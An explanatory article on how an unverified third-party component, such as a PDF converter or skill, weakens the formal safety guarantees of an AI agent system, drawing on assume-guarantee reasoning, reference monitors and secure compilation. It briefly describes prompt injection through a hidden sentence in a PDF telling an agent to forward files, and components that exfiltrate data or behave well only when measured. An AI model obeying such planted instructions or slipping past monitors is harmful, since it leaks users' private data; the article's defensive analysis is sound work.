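# How one unverified component affects the safety guarantees of an AI agent system

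## What is a safety guarantee for an agent system, and what counts as an unverified component?

An agent system is a language model that calls tools in a loop, together with everything the loop loads: the tools, software packages, stored memory, settings, folders of instructions called skills, and sometimes other agents. People use such systems to write software, handle mail and search company files. Few operators build every part themselves, and a typical installation combines a model from a large AI company with add-ons that strangers published online. Each separately supplied part is a component, and a component is unverified when nobody has established how it behaves.

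Computer security has dealt with untrusted parts for decades, and the popular answer is that one bad part ruins everything. That is true of some guarantees and false of others. Telling them apart takes a few definitions, and they are easier to follow with an example. Suppose an agent reads a user's mail and private files and can send mail. The user has also installed a PDF converter, the work of a third party, which turns PDF files into plain text. The user has four requirements:

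- **P1:** No mail leaves for an outside address without approval.
- **P2:** Private file contents never reach outsiders.
- **P3:** Every request gets an answer.
- **P4:** Converted text is faithful to the PDF.

### The agent loop and what it loads

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the contract that arrived this morning and mail the summary to the user's manager. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's handling of such a request as a loop over a growing list of messages.

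1. The program that runs the loop gathers the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request, and passes all of it to the model as text.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the arguments for it, in a format the program can parse.
3. If the model has returned a tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the result to the list.
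4. The program passes the longer list back to the model and continues from step 2 until a final answer appears.

For the contract, the loop would run the mail reader, the converter and the mail sender in that order, then end with a short confirmation. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex has the same core loop, with added mechanisms to manage how much text the model takes in.

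The model only produces text, and the surrounding program controls whether a tool call runs, so the program can block a call the model has written. The converter's output goes into the context window, the text the model reads before its next step, alongside the user's request.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists the add-on components that the program's "bare mode" leaves out: hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments), skills, custom commands, subagents, plugins, MCP servers, automatic memory and CLAUDE.md (a file of standing instructions). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic recommends bare mode for automated jobs that need the same result on every machine, so an ordinary start evidently depends a good deal on each machine's local setup.

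Skills are the newest of the major add-on formats and the least like ordinary software. A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a PDF skill as its example, which loads in three stages. At startup, only the skill's name and a one-line description enter the context window. If the model judges from the description that the skill fits a request, the agent reads in the full instructions, which tell it to run a bundled script called extract.py. The agent then runs the script, but only the output enters the context window, so the model uses the result without seeing the code that produced it. The user's converter could also be an MCP server or an ordinary software package. In all these forms, a stranger's code runs inside the system and its output reaches the model.

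### Safety, liveness and noninterference

To state requirements exactly, computer scientists describe a system by its traces, where a trace is the sequence of events in one run. *Soteria* (2026), a system for verifying agents' plans, records each event as a tool, its arguments and its result. A property of traces is the set of acceptable traces.

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. In a bakery with a queue, "nobody is served out of turn" is a safety property: a violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing the baker does afterwards undoes it. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, built that irreparability into their formal definition. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, writes it for a property $L$ as

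$$\forall \sigma \notin L\;\; \exists k\;\; \forall \rho:\;\; \sigma[1..k]\cdot\rho \notin L$$

If a run $\sigma$ violates $L$, then some finite opening stretch of it, its first $k$ events, is already beyond repair, whatever continuation $\rho$ follows. P1 has this form. Writing $t[i]$ for the $i$-th event of a trace, it reads

$$\forall i:\;\; \text{OutsideMail}(t[i]) \Rightarrow \exists j < i:\; \text{Approves}(t[j], t[i])$$

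*Soteria* gives a rule of the same shape for a booking agent, which may cancel a reservation only after looking up that same reservation.

A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as everyone in the bakery queue getting bread. Here no opening stretch is ever beyond repair. For every finite beginning $\alpha$ there is some continuation $\beta$ that satisfies the property:

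$$\forall \alpha\;\; \exists \beta:\;\; \alpha\cdot\beta \in L$$

P3 is a liveness property, and its formula differs from P1's mainly in the direction of one inequality:

$$\forall i:\;\; \text{Request}(t[i]) \Rightarrow \exists j > i:\; \text{Answers}(t[j], t[i])$$

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) includes this requirement among the sixteen properties it defines for an agent that coordinates tools and other agents. No finite log can show a breach of P3, because the answer might still come. Operators who want something they can check set a deadline, such as "an answer within ten minutes", which turns the requirement into a safety property. An agent that does nothing satisfies P1, P2 and P4 and fails only P3, so a defence that works by blocking things can protect P1 but break P3 without anyone noticing.

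P2 needs a different kind of definition. Imagine a hotel receptionist who must not reveal who is staying there. If the receptionist tells callers "I can't comment" about guests and "nobody of that name" about everyone else, neither reply gives anything away when heard alone, and yet the policy leaks every name. The fault lies in the difference between two replies. Noninterference is the requirement that no such difference exists: secret inputs make no difference to what outsiders see. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, expresses it as

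$$\text{test}(\alpha, a) = \text{test}(\text{purge}(\alpha, \text{dom}(a)),\, a)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the history so far, $a$ is an action by some observer, $\text{dom}(a)$ is that observer's security domain, and $\text{test}$ is the output the observer gets. The function $\text{purge}$ deletes from the history every action by parties who must not influence the observer. The system is secure if this deletion never changes the output.

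For the mail agent, P2 says that if two runs start out identical except for the contents of the private files, outsiders see the same thing in both. A mail reading "let's meet at three" looks harmless in any log. It breaches P2 if a different figure in a private file would have made it "let's meet at four". Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, showed in general that noninterference is a property of a system's whole set of traces and that no inspection of traces one at a time can decide it. (Models that pick words at random complicate the comparison, because two runs may differ for no reason at all. Costa and colleagues assume a deterministic model when they prove their secrecy result.)

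Read this way, P2 is so strict that it forbids mailing a private contract to an outside lawyer even when the user wants to, unless the policy adds an exception. Rushby's version allows for an exception by letting information flow down only through a designated "downgrader", a role the approval step could play. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive for agents and settle for a weaker property, which stops private data from being copied directly into outgoing calls but doesn't stop an observer from inferring things from which calls the agent makes. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a cruder substitute that forbids writing to the network after reading a file. That rule is an ordinary safety property and easy to enforce, but an agent under it could never send mail again once it had opened a file.

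P1 and P2 are also independent of each other. If a user approves an email without noticing the salary table pasted into it, P1 holds but P2 is violated.

The remaining property, P4, has the form of a safety property because it requires $\text{Faithful}(x, y)$ to hold for every conversion of a PDF $x$ into text $y$. In *Soteria*'s terms it is a postcondition, a condition relating a tool's inputs to its outputs. Before anyone can check it, someone has to define "faithful" for tables, scanned pages and white text on a white background. A reader of the log can then detect a violation only with both the PDF and the text. Faithfulness also doesn't protect the agent from malicious instructions in the PDF itself. If the contract contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to forward the user's files, a perfectly faithful converter will pass that sentence on.

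### Guarantees and the parts they rest on

None of P1 to P4 is a guarantee yet. A guarantee is a property together with the assumptions under which someone has established it:

$$A_1 \land A_2 \land \dots \land A_n \;\Rightarrow\; L$$

The operating-system kernel seL4, whose developers have a machine-checked proof of its correctness, is a good model of how to write down the assumptions behind a guarantee. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, about 340 lines of assembly code that the proof assumes are correct, about 1,200 lines of start-up code that it leaves out, and hardware that works as advertised. It also covers device drivers. An ordinary driver can misbehave without breaking the kernel's security, but a driver for a device that writes directly to memory can overwrite the kernel, and the developers say that such drivers must be verified for the proof to carry over.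 So an unverified driver may leave the kernel's guarantee intact or void it entirely, depending on what the driver can reach.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018) found in *BP* that outsiders tend to skip the fine print of formal proofs. In February 2018, Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free", though the project's own FAQ explains why the proofs don't show this. They also describe how an assumption can fail in a row-hammer attack, where the attacker changes memory cells without writing to them. This breaks the unstated assumption that only a write to a cell can change it, so the proof, though not refuted, no longer guarantees anything about that machine.

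Guarantees for agents often rest on larger assumptions. *VET Your Agent* (2025), a scheme for authenticating what an agent has done without trusting the computer that hosts it, assumes that every external component behaves according to its specified interface, and it does not guarantee liveness. Applied to the mail agent, it would assume that the converter behaves as specified, which is the point in doubt, and it would not cover P3.

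The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, contrast it with the much larger body of software that can misbehave without harming security. In their example of a digitally signed message, the disk that stores the message and the network that carries it are outside the base because the signature check exposes any alteration. They add that a faulty part outside the base may still make the system refuse access it should have granted, but cannot make it grant access it should have refused.

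That caveat means a system has a separate trusted computing base for each requirement. Suppose the converter hangs forever. P1 still holds, since no mail goes out. If the loop has no time limit, P3 fails, so the converter is part of P3's trusted computing base. It is part of P4's too, unless something else checks its output. Whether it is part of P1's depends on the installation, because a script running with the user's own privileges could open a network connection and send mail without using the mail tool. An unverified component takes away a guarantee only when that guarantee's assumptions cover the component.

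Papers disagree about whether the model belongs in the trusted base. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, trusts its own managers, the operating system and the human who approves actions, but explicitly does not trust skills or model output to enforce policy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, includes the model's weights and the system prompt in the base, but also advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, which is hard to reconcile with trusting the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that including the model makes the base probabilistic, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy. Excluding the model limits what a system can guarantee. *Agent libOS* does not claim to stop untrusted text from changing the model's plan, so its guarantees can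 only cover what the runtime allows that plan to do.

### Three ways of being unverified

The simplest case is a component that nobody has inspected. The user's converter may be a page of instructions and a short script that nobody has read, though a competent programmer could. Li and colleagues report that the major skill marketplaces, which hold hundreds of thousands of packages, require no security review before publication.

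Other components cannot be inspected. If the converter runs on its vendor's server, the user sees only its inputs and outputs, though the vendor could inspect it and vouch for what it found. Model weights are a harder case, because even someone who has the whole file has no method for deriving from it what the model will do on all inputs. Skills partly belong in this category, even though they are readable text. As Li and colleagues point out, inspecting a skill reveals its contents, but not all the behaviours those contents will produce across all the requests a user might make.

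A component can also have changed since it was inspected, in which case even a correct review may no longer apply. Under the skill format, the user approves a skill by its identity, not a particular version of its contents, so the author, or someone who has stolen the author's password, can rewrite the instructions after installation without needing new approval. A script that downloads code when it runs can change its behavior without a new version of the skill, and a remote service can change without the user seeing any sign of it.

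In all of these cases, the unverified component may still work correctly. When a component that a guarantee depends on turns out to be unverified, the guarantee is lost because the argument no longer establishes the property, but the property itself may still hold. For example, if we know that P1 holds when the converter behaves correctly, but know nothing about the converter, we can't conclude either that P1 holds or that it fails. An operator can still estimate how likely P1 is to hold, and a high probability may be reason enough to install the converter without a guarantee.

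People also make the opposite mistake of treating a clean record as a guarantee. If the log is complete and the converter cannot tamper with it, a year without an unapproved mail shows that P1 held for that year. But it is little evidence about whether the converter was built to misbehave only on a particular file or date. The same log cannot show whether P2 held even for that year, because detecting a leak would require knowing how the mails would have differed if the files had been different, which the log does not record.

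## How do proofs about the parts become a proof about the whole, and what does one missing proof do?

Every guarantee for the mail agent rests on assumptions, many of them about other components. If someone proves that those components meet these assumptions, the final guarantee no longer depends on them and holds for the whole system. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified each process in a network by a pair of assertions, much like the conditions that hold before and after an ordinary program runs. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, credit Misra and Chandy with the first theorem they know of that let components safely rely on each other, and cite C. B. Jones (1983) for the general form of such specifications.

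### The basic rule, applied to P1

The rule combines two proofs:

$$\frac{M_1 \models A \Rightarrow G \qquad\quad M_2 \models A}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models G}$$

If component $M_1$ ensures property $G$ whenever its surroundings satisfy property $A$, and component $M_2$ ensures $A$, then $M_1$ and $M_2$ running together ensure $G$. Abadi and Lamport treat each component as a formula describing the runs it allows. Two components together allow only the runs that satisfy both formulas, so every run of $M_1$ and $M_2$ together satisfies both $A \Rightarrow G$ and $A$, and therefore $G$.

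For P1 (no mail leaves for an outside address without approval), let $M_1$ be the program that runs the loop, including its mail sender, and let $M_2$ be the PDF converter. We ignore any other components for now. The mail sender checks an approval log before sending each outside mail, and the program adds an entry to that log only when the user clicks "approve". These checks alone don't establish P1, because a converter running with the user's privileges could send mail itself or forge an approval. So $A$ has to be that the converter opens no network connections and never writes to the approval log. The proof then goes as follows.

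1. Suppose a mail leaves for an outside address at step $i$.
2. By $A$, the converter didn't send it, so the mail sender did.
3. The mail sender must have found an approval for it, logged at some earlier step $j$.
4. By $A$, the converter didn't write that entry, so the user approved the mail, and P1 holds.

The proof requires no assumption about the model, since any mail the model requests still goes through the mail sender. It also doesn't require the converter to convert correctly. A converter that garbles every table violates P4 but still satisfies $A$. Abadi and Lamport observe that the assumptions one component must make about another are usually much simpler than the other's full specification, so an operator has considerably less to verify.

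### When each part relies on the other

In practice the converter would rely on the loop too. If a file name contains a hidden shell command, a careless converter may run it, so a proof that the converter satisfies $A$ might have to assume that the loop passes only well-formed file names. The proof about the loop might in turn assume that the converter hasn't altered the loop's settings. Each proof now assumes what the other proves. Abadi and Plotkin (1993), in *A Logical View of Composition*, discuss the tempting rule for such cases:

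$$\frac{M_1 \models G_2 \Rightarrow G_1 \qquad\quad M_2 \models G_1 \Rightarrow G_2}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models G_1 \land G_2}$$

They point out that this reasoning is circular and unsound in general, because both premises hold in a run where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are both false. But it is sound for safety properties under some extra conditions.

Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the variable $d$ into $c$, the other copies $c$ into $d$, and both variables start at 0. Each program keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other does, and when they run together both variables do stay at 0. Each program also eventually sets its own variable to 1 if the other does. The proofs of these two conditional claims are correct, but it would be false to conclude that both variables eventually become 1, since neither ever changes from 0.

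The safety case works by induction over time. Abadi and Lamport read a contract to mean that if the assumption holds through step $n$, the guarantee holds through step $n+1$. Both guarantees hold at the start. If both hold through step $n$, each contract implies that its own guarantee holds through step $n+1$, so neither ever fails. The extra step matters because plain "$A$ implies $G$" also allows runs in which a component breaks its guarantee first and its surroundings break the assumption later, as Abadi and Lamport explain in a note on the paper.

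When a liveness property fails, there may be no first component to break its contract, because there is no particular moment at which something has failed to happen. If the loop answers the user only after the converter delivers its text, and the converter delivers its text only after the loop confirms the page range, both can wait forever and honour their contracts while P3 fails. Tsay's rules permit liveness assumptions, but Abadi and Lamport advise writing assumptions as safety properties where possible.

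Even for safety properties, a proof for each part may not be enough. Abadi and Lamport connect two queues, each with room for $N$ items, to make one with room for $2N+1$. In one of the two styles of specification they consider, the specifications of the two smaller queues don't together imply the specification of the larger one, because they allow both queues to act at the same instant and the larger queue's specification doesn't. Abadi and Lamport have to add the assumption that different components' outputs never change simultaneously. That assumption is about how the parts are connected, so someone who only collected proofs of the individual parts would have missed it.

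### What is left when one proof is missing

Suppose nobody has verified the converter. The premise $M_2 \models A$ is gone, and what remains is

$$M_1 \models A \Rightarrow \text{P1}$$

This means that no unapproved mail leaves as long as the converter opens no network connections and never writes to the approval log. This is still a proven theorem about the loop, but it is no longer enough to prove P1. If the converter breaks $A$, the loop satisfies its contract whatever happens next. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) call the guarantee vacuous in that case.

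The conditional theorem is still useful because it lets a reviewer look for two kinds of behaviour in the converter instead of trying to understand all of it.

A missing proof affects only the guarantees that relied on it. If the loop and the converter relied on each other, losing the converter's proof makes both guarantees conditional. But if the user's bank requires a code from the user's phone before each payment, and the bank's argument for that safeguard assumes nothing about the user's computer, an unverified converter doesn't affect that argument.

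### Enforcing the assumption instead of proving it

An operator who can't prove that the converter satisfies $A$ may still be able to enforce $A$. The operating system can run the converter in a process with no network access and no permission to write to the log. The missing premise then becomes $M_2 \parallel E \models A$, where $E$ is the enforcement mechanism, and someone has to prove this for every possible $M_2$. That proof depends on the operating system, which the operator already trusted, rather than on a stranger's script.

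Fred Schneider worked out what such enforcement can achieve. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy, as firewalls and operating-system access controls do. He proves that they can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- A monitor observes only the current run, so the policy must judge each run by itself. This excludes noninterference, and with it P2.
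- A monitor has no information about the future. It must stop a run that currently breaks the policy, even if a later step would have put things right. This excludes P3.
- A monitor that rejects a run does so after finitely many steps, so every forbidden run must have a finite opening stretch that is already beyond repair.

One of his examples is the crude substitute for P2 that forbids sending anything after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The first read moves it to the second state, where it stops the program at any attempt to send.

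Monitors that work by halting the agent can't enforce every safety property. For example, they can't enforce the ten-minute deadline for answers, because time keeps passing after the agent stops. If the deadline is instead a limit on the agent's steps, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the agent just before the limit, but the user then gets no answer.

The monitor must also be able to stop the program, receive a correct and complete account of the relevant steps, and be protected from interference by the program. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule against sending covers only the ways its author has identified. But monitors are easy to combine, because several running together enforce all of their policies.

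*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor that checks each tool call an agent proposes before it runs. Each of ContrAgent's contracts pairs an assumption about the agent's environment (tool results, user input, permissions) with a guarantee about the agent's actions. In the paper's example, a contract requires approval before any refund and caps the amount at \$42, so ContrAgent blocks a \$50 refund even after approval.

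Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks where written procedures forbid some of the requests. Without the procedures, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 32% of the forbidden tasks safely and completed 91% of the permitted ones. Putting the procedures in the prompt raised safety to 94% but cut completion to 64%. With ContrAgent, safety was 98% and completion was 90%. When they switched to a weaker model, safety with prompting dropped to 45% while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%, as one would expect of a guarantee that doesn't assume a well-behaved model.

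ContrAgent relies on the agent affecting the world only through the tool calls it checks. It can withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done. If the user's converter mailed out a file during a conversion, ContrAgent would detect only an ordinary request to convert a PDF. Liveness is also hard for ContrAgent to enforce. A contract that requires a confirmation after each refund stays open until the session ends. ContrAgent then reminds the agent and records a failure if no confirmation follows.

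### Failure rates in place of proofs

For many components, and certainly for language models, nobody can prove that the component always behaves, but someone may be able to measure how often it doesn't. Suppose a guarantee holds whenever all $n$ parts behave, and let $F_i$ be the event that part $i$ misbehaves in a given run. Then

$$\Pr(\text{guarantee fails}) \;\le\; \Pr(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n) \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(F_i)\Big)$$

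The right-hand side is called the union bound, and it holds however the failures are related. For twenty parts it works out like this:

| What is known about the twenty parts | Chance that at least one misbehaves |
|---|---|
| Each fails in 1% of runs | at most 20% |
| Each fails in 1% of runs, independently | 18.2% |
| Each fails in 1% of runs, always the same runs | 1% |
| Nineteen fail in 1% of runs, one in 5% | at most 24% |
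| Nineteen fail in 1% of runs, one has no known rate | at most 100% |

The independent case is $1 - 0.99^{20}$. In the last row, the other nineteen measurements no longer give a useful upper bound, because the unmeasured part might fail every time. Assuming independence wouldn't help, because the nineteen known parts would give 17.4% and the unknown one could raise that to anything up to 100%. The real rate may still be tiny, since the bound reflects only what the operator can rule out. Even a loose limit on the last part helps a lot, as the 5% row shows.

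Bensalem and colleagues apply this approach to agents that control machines, such as a care robot. They propose checking a plan in three layers: against the user's wishes and policy ($U$), against the state of the world ($O$), and during the movement itself ($F$). The chain rule of probability then gives

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|OU}$$

where each factor is the chance that a layer holds given that the earlier ones did. This is exact and needs no assumption of independence, which is useful because layers built on the same language model may well fail together.

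Another formula in the paper is wrong in that situation. It takes the union bound and adds back the chance of each pair of layers failing together, and the paper presents the result as a lower limit on safety. Suppose three layers all fail in the same 10% of runs. The formula gives a lower limit of 100%, but the true figure is 90%.

Getting the rates is the harder problem. Bensalem and colleagues say that an operator must measure them again whenever the model changes, and that standard statistical methods don't directly apply because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps. A malicious component makes this even harder, since it may behave well whenever anyone measures it.

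### Recent contracts for AI components

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a "composition calculus" for the pipelines that companies use to build and deploy machine-learning systems. Each component carries machine-readable safety claims with links to the evidence, and rules compute the claims for anything built from those components. For example, if 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate are merged with 2,000 that are 80% accurate, a weighted average gives 92% for the merged set. For two models that vote together, Zhao suggests using the lower of their robustness scores, so a pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would get 0.6.

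The weighted average is correct if the scores are shares of correct documents. The minimum rule is a choice, and although Zhao calls it conservative, it can give too high a score. Suppose each score is the share of attacks a model withstands, and the pair gives a right answer only when both models do. If the two models fail on different attacks, the pair withstands only 40% of them.

Zhao's rules for dependencies handle a missing check more cautiously. In the example, a chatbot counts as "truthful" only if someone has verified both the accuracy of its documents and its ability to find the right ones, so one missing check can block deployment. But the rule doesn't show that these checks are sufficient, since a chatbot could pass both and still misquote what it found.

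*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the classical method. It describes an agent's workflow as a graph of steps, each with conditions that must hold before it and conditions it should establish. It uses Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, to verify that earlier steps establish what later ones need. In one workflow, the check found that a step for verifying a software fix never received the evidence it relied on from an earlier step, because it ran without the previous conversation in its context window.

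The proofs rest on an assumption called *LLMExec*, that the model is locally correct. Writing $\Pi$ for the state before step $i$ and $\Pi'$ for a state the model can produce from it, the assumption is

$$\Pi \models \text{pre}_i \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \Pi':\; \Pi' \models \text{post}_i$$

*LLMExec* has "there exists $\Pi'$" where the basic rule would need "for all $\Pi'$", so a model that completes a step correctly once in a thousand attempts satisfies it. Verifying a workflow therefore shows that the steps of its plan fit together, given the written conditions, but not that any particular run will succeed.

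The test results fit that reading. Across five models, verified workflows solved 58.27% of 50 hard software problems, compared with 43.47% for workflows that failed verification. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.60% and 27.53%. Checking the plan is evidently worthwhile, but many runs with a sound plan still fail. Wang and colleagues also check individual runs afterwards, partly by using another language model as the judge. A language model also generated the conditions, and a manual review found errors in 36 of the 1,460. Correcting those errors changed none of the verdicts.

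Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove in Lean that the program calling the model restricts the flow of labelled data. The proof doesn't assume that the model is correct at any step, and it covers every agent written in their language, including agents that generate and run code. The theorem is a form of noninterference, so it bears on P2, but it doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. It also doesn't guarantee that an answer will arrive or that a converted PDF is accurate.

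## Which properties can be proved whatever the unverified component does?

An operator who confines the converter instead of verifying it needs a proof that covers every converter anyone could write, malicious ones included. Computer scientists call a property with such a proof robust. A program robustly satisfies a property if it satisfies the property when linked with every possible piece of surrounding code. Abate, Blanco and colleagues, in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, write $C[P]$ for a program $P$ linked with surrounding code $C$. For a property $L$, the definition is

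$$\forall C\;\; \forall t:\;\; C[P] \rightsquigarrow t \;\Rightarrow\; t \in L$$

where $C[P] \rightsquigarrow t$ means that the combination can produce the trace $t$. For the mail agent, $P$ is the code the operator trusts, namely the loop and its mail sender, and $C$ is the converter.

Patrignani and Garg, in *Robustly Safe Compilation*, give the example of a payment function that asks for a PIN before it deducts more than 10 euros from an account. On its own, the function never makes a large deduction without a PIN. It does not have this property robustly, because hostile machine code in the same program could set the amount to 500 euros and jump straight to the instructions for small payments.

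### Why P1 depends on who can reach the network

P1 requires the user's approval before any mail leaves for an outside address. Suppose the converter can open its own network connections. Then no loop that runs the converter robustly satisfies P1, however carefully someone wrote it:

1. Let $C$ be a converter that, as soon as it starts, sends an outside address a mail the user has never seen.
2. The trace then contains an outside mail with no earlier approval, which violates P1.
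3. Nothing in the loop's code can prevent this, so the same $C$ defeats every loop.

Abate and colleagues describe two remedies for this general problem. An operator can weaken the property by recording which component caused each event and counting only the events caused by the trusted program. P1 would become "the mail sender sends no outside mail without approval". That can be proved, but it doesn't protect a user if the converter sends their contract out through its own connection. Alternatively, the operator can prevent the surrounding code from causing the bad event at all.

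For the mail agent, this requires a gateway, a small trusted program that every outgoing message must pass through. The gateway takes over the mail sender's check of the approval log, and the operating system keeps all untrusted code away from both the network and the log. The earlier proof of P1 then holds for every converter, because the system enforces the proof's assumptions. The log must record the exact text that the user approved. If it recorded only that the user had approved a mail to Anna, malicious code could change the text after the approval.

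Patrignani and Garg impose a similar condition on memory. Hostile code may not refer to the memory locations that a property is about. Otherwise, it could overwrite them, and only trivial properties would hold robustly.

In *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\**, Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues (2023) built a small web server in F\*, a programming language that checks proofs about code. The server is verified, but the request handler, which decides how to reply to each visitor, can be any code. The handler can reach files and the network only through a library that checks each action before it happens. It may open files in one folder, and read and close the files it has opened, but it may not write anything. To reply, it has to pass its text to a function that belongs to the server.

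The server has to make some checks before the handler acts. If it only inspected the handler's record after the handler had finished, it might detect that the handler had already read the password file and sent it away. Other checks can wait until the handler returns. For example, if the handler reports success without having replied, the server detects this and sends the visitor an error message.

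F\* has checked a proof that every request gets a response, whichever handler the operator installs, as long as the handler is written in a subset of F\* and eventually finishes. *SecRef* (2025) proves a similar result for verified programs that share writable memory with unverified code.

### Keeping a robust property after compilation

Programmers usually prove things about source code, where the surrounding code has to obey the rules of the programming language. What runs is machine code, and hostile machine code can break those rules, as the PIN example showed. Abate and colleagues ask what a compiler, together with the linker, operating system and hardware, must do for robust properties to survive. For properties of single runs, such as P1, the condition is

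$$\forall P\;\; \forall C_T\;\; \forall t:\;\; C_T[P{\downarrow}] \rightsquigarrow t \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, C_S:\; C_S[P] \rightsquigarrow t$$

Here $P{\downarrow}$ is the compiled program, $C_T$ is hostile machine code, and $C_S$ is surrounding code in the source language. In words, if machine code can mount an attack on the compiled program, some source code could have mounted the same attack on the original program. A robust proof about the source program already rules out those attacks.

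Abate and colleagues order a large family of such conditions by strength. The main divisions are these:

| The requirement compares | Mail-agent example | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| nothing: it judges each run alone | P1 | confine the surrounding code and stop it from altering the program's data |
| several runs of one program | P2 | also stop it from reading the program's data |
| runs of different programs | an updated loop sends the same mails as the old one | also stop it from reading the program's code |

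P1 can hold even in a system where the converter reads all of the loop's memory, because P1 is checked on each trace separately and the ability to read adds no new traces. Suppose the memory contains the password "heron", and a hostile converter reads it and uses it in an attack. Source code that can't read the memory could contain "heron" by a lucky guess and carry out the same attack, producing the same trace.

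Noninterference compares two runs, for example one with the password "heron" and one with "otter". A single piece of source code has to reproduce the attacks in both runs, but a fixed guess can match only one password. Being able to read the data therefore gives the attacker something new, so protecting P2 requires hiding the data.

Properties that compare two programs are even harder to guarantee. Abate and colleagues consider two programs that differ only in instructions that never run. Both read a number from the surrounding code and print it, so in the source language they always print the same thing. After compilation, surrounding machine code that can read the programs' instructions could tell them apart and give 1 to one program and 2 to the other. Preventing this may require padding all compiled programs to the same length, and even padding fails if the attacker can measure time.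 Most operators don't need this much protection.

A compiler can meet a demanding criterion and still fail a simpler one. For years, most research in this area aimed at full abstraction, which requires that if no source code can distinguish two programs, then no machine code can distinguish their compiled versions. Abate and colleagues construct a compiler that is fully abstract and correct in the usual sense, but breaks the property "never output 42". Their source function takes true or false and always returns 0. The compiled version takes numbers, and outputs 42 if it receives a number above 2, which no source program could send. Every compiled function of this type does the same, so machine code can't use the flaw to distinguish two of them.

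### Components that go bad during a run

Dividing a system into a trusted program and a hostile remainder is too crude for many systems. The converter's author may well be honest but have left a bug that an attacker can trigger with a specially made PDF. *When Good Components Go Bad* (Abate, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2018) studies systems of components that all distrust one another. Each component has a fixed interface that lists its privileges, meaning what it may call. The system protects each component from the others until that component reaches undefined behaviour, which is an operation the language gives no meaning, such as writing past the end of an array. The paper assumes that an attacker controls the component from then on and can use its privileges, but no others.

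Their example is a program with three components. A parser reads requests from the network, a processor computes and sends the replies, and a validator checks the data before the processor sends it. The program should reply only to requests that really arrived, and should send only valid data. Three possible bugs have different consequences:

- A bug in the parser lets an attacker pass invented requests to the processor. Replies may now answer requests that never arrived, but the data is still valid.
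- The processor reaches undefined behaviour if anyone calls it before it has been set up. A hostile parser might seem able to exploit this, but the parser sets up the processor before it reads any input, so the opportunity has passed by the time an attacker can take over.
- A bug in the processor's main calculation breaks both requirements, because the processor can send whatever it likes.

The argument about the set-up step works only because the parser is trusted until something goes wrong. Earlier models treated every component that might have a bug as hostile from the start. Large C programs almost always have bugs, so those models guaranteed very little about such programs.

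*When Good Components Go Bad* also describes an improved design in which only the validator reads requests and sends replies, while the parser and processor only do calculations for it. Both requirements then hold even when an attacker controls the parser and the processor. The corresponding design for the mail agent gives only the gateway permission to send and restricts the converter to turning files into text.

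The formal definition replays an attack. Suppose the compiled system has produced a bad sequence of events $m$.

1. Run the source program. It reproduces $m$ up to the point where some component reaches undefined behaviour.
2. Replace that component with other code that has the same interface and no undefined behaviour, and start again. This run gets further.
3. Repeat until a run reproduces all of $m$.

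A compiler is secure if this always works. A programmer can then rule out an attack by showing that no series of replacements leads to it, without studying the machine code.

The 2018 work proves that a compiler for a small, specially designed language is secure in this sense, if the target machine has built-in barriers between components. The proof assistant Coq checked most of the proof, which is around 22,000 lines long, including definitions. It did not check the compiler's ordinary correctness or one step that joins partial runs. The project also includes two ways to build the barriers on simpler machines. Neither has a proof, but one was tested with randomly generated programs.

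In *SECOMP*, Thibault, Blanco and colleagues (2024) extended the result to C, the first proof of this strength for a mainstream language. They started from CompCert, a C compiler that already had a machine-checked proof of correctness. C is a natural target because Microsoft and Chrome attribute around 70% of their serious security bugs to memory errors, a form of undefined behaviour. While working on the proof, they found that the compiler had to protect function arguments stored on the stack, because a malicious caller could otherwise change them after the call.

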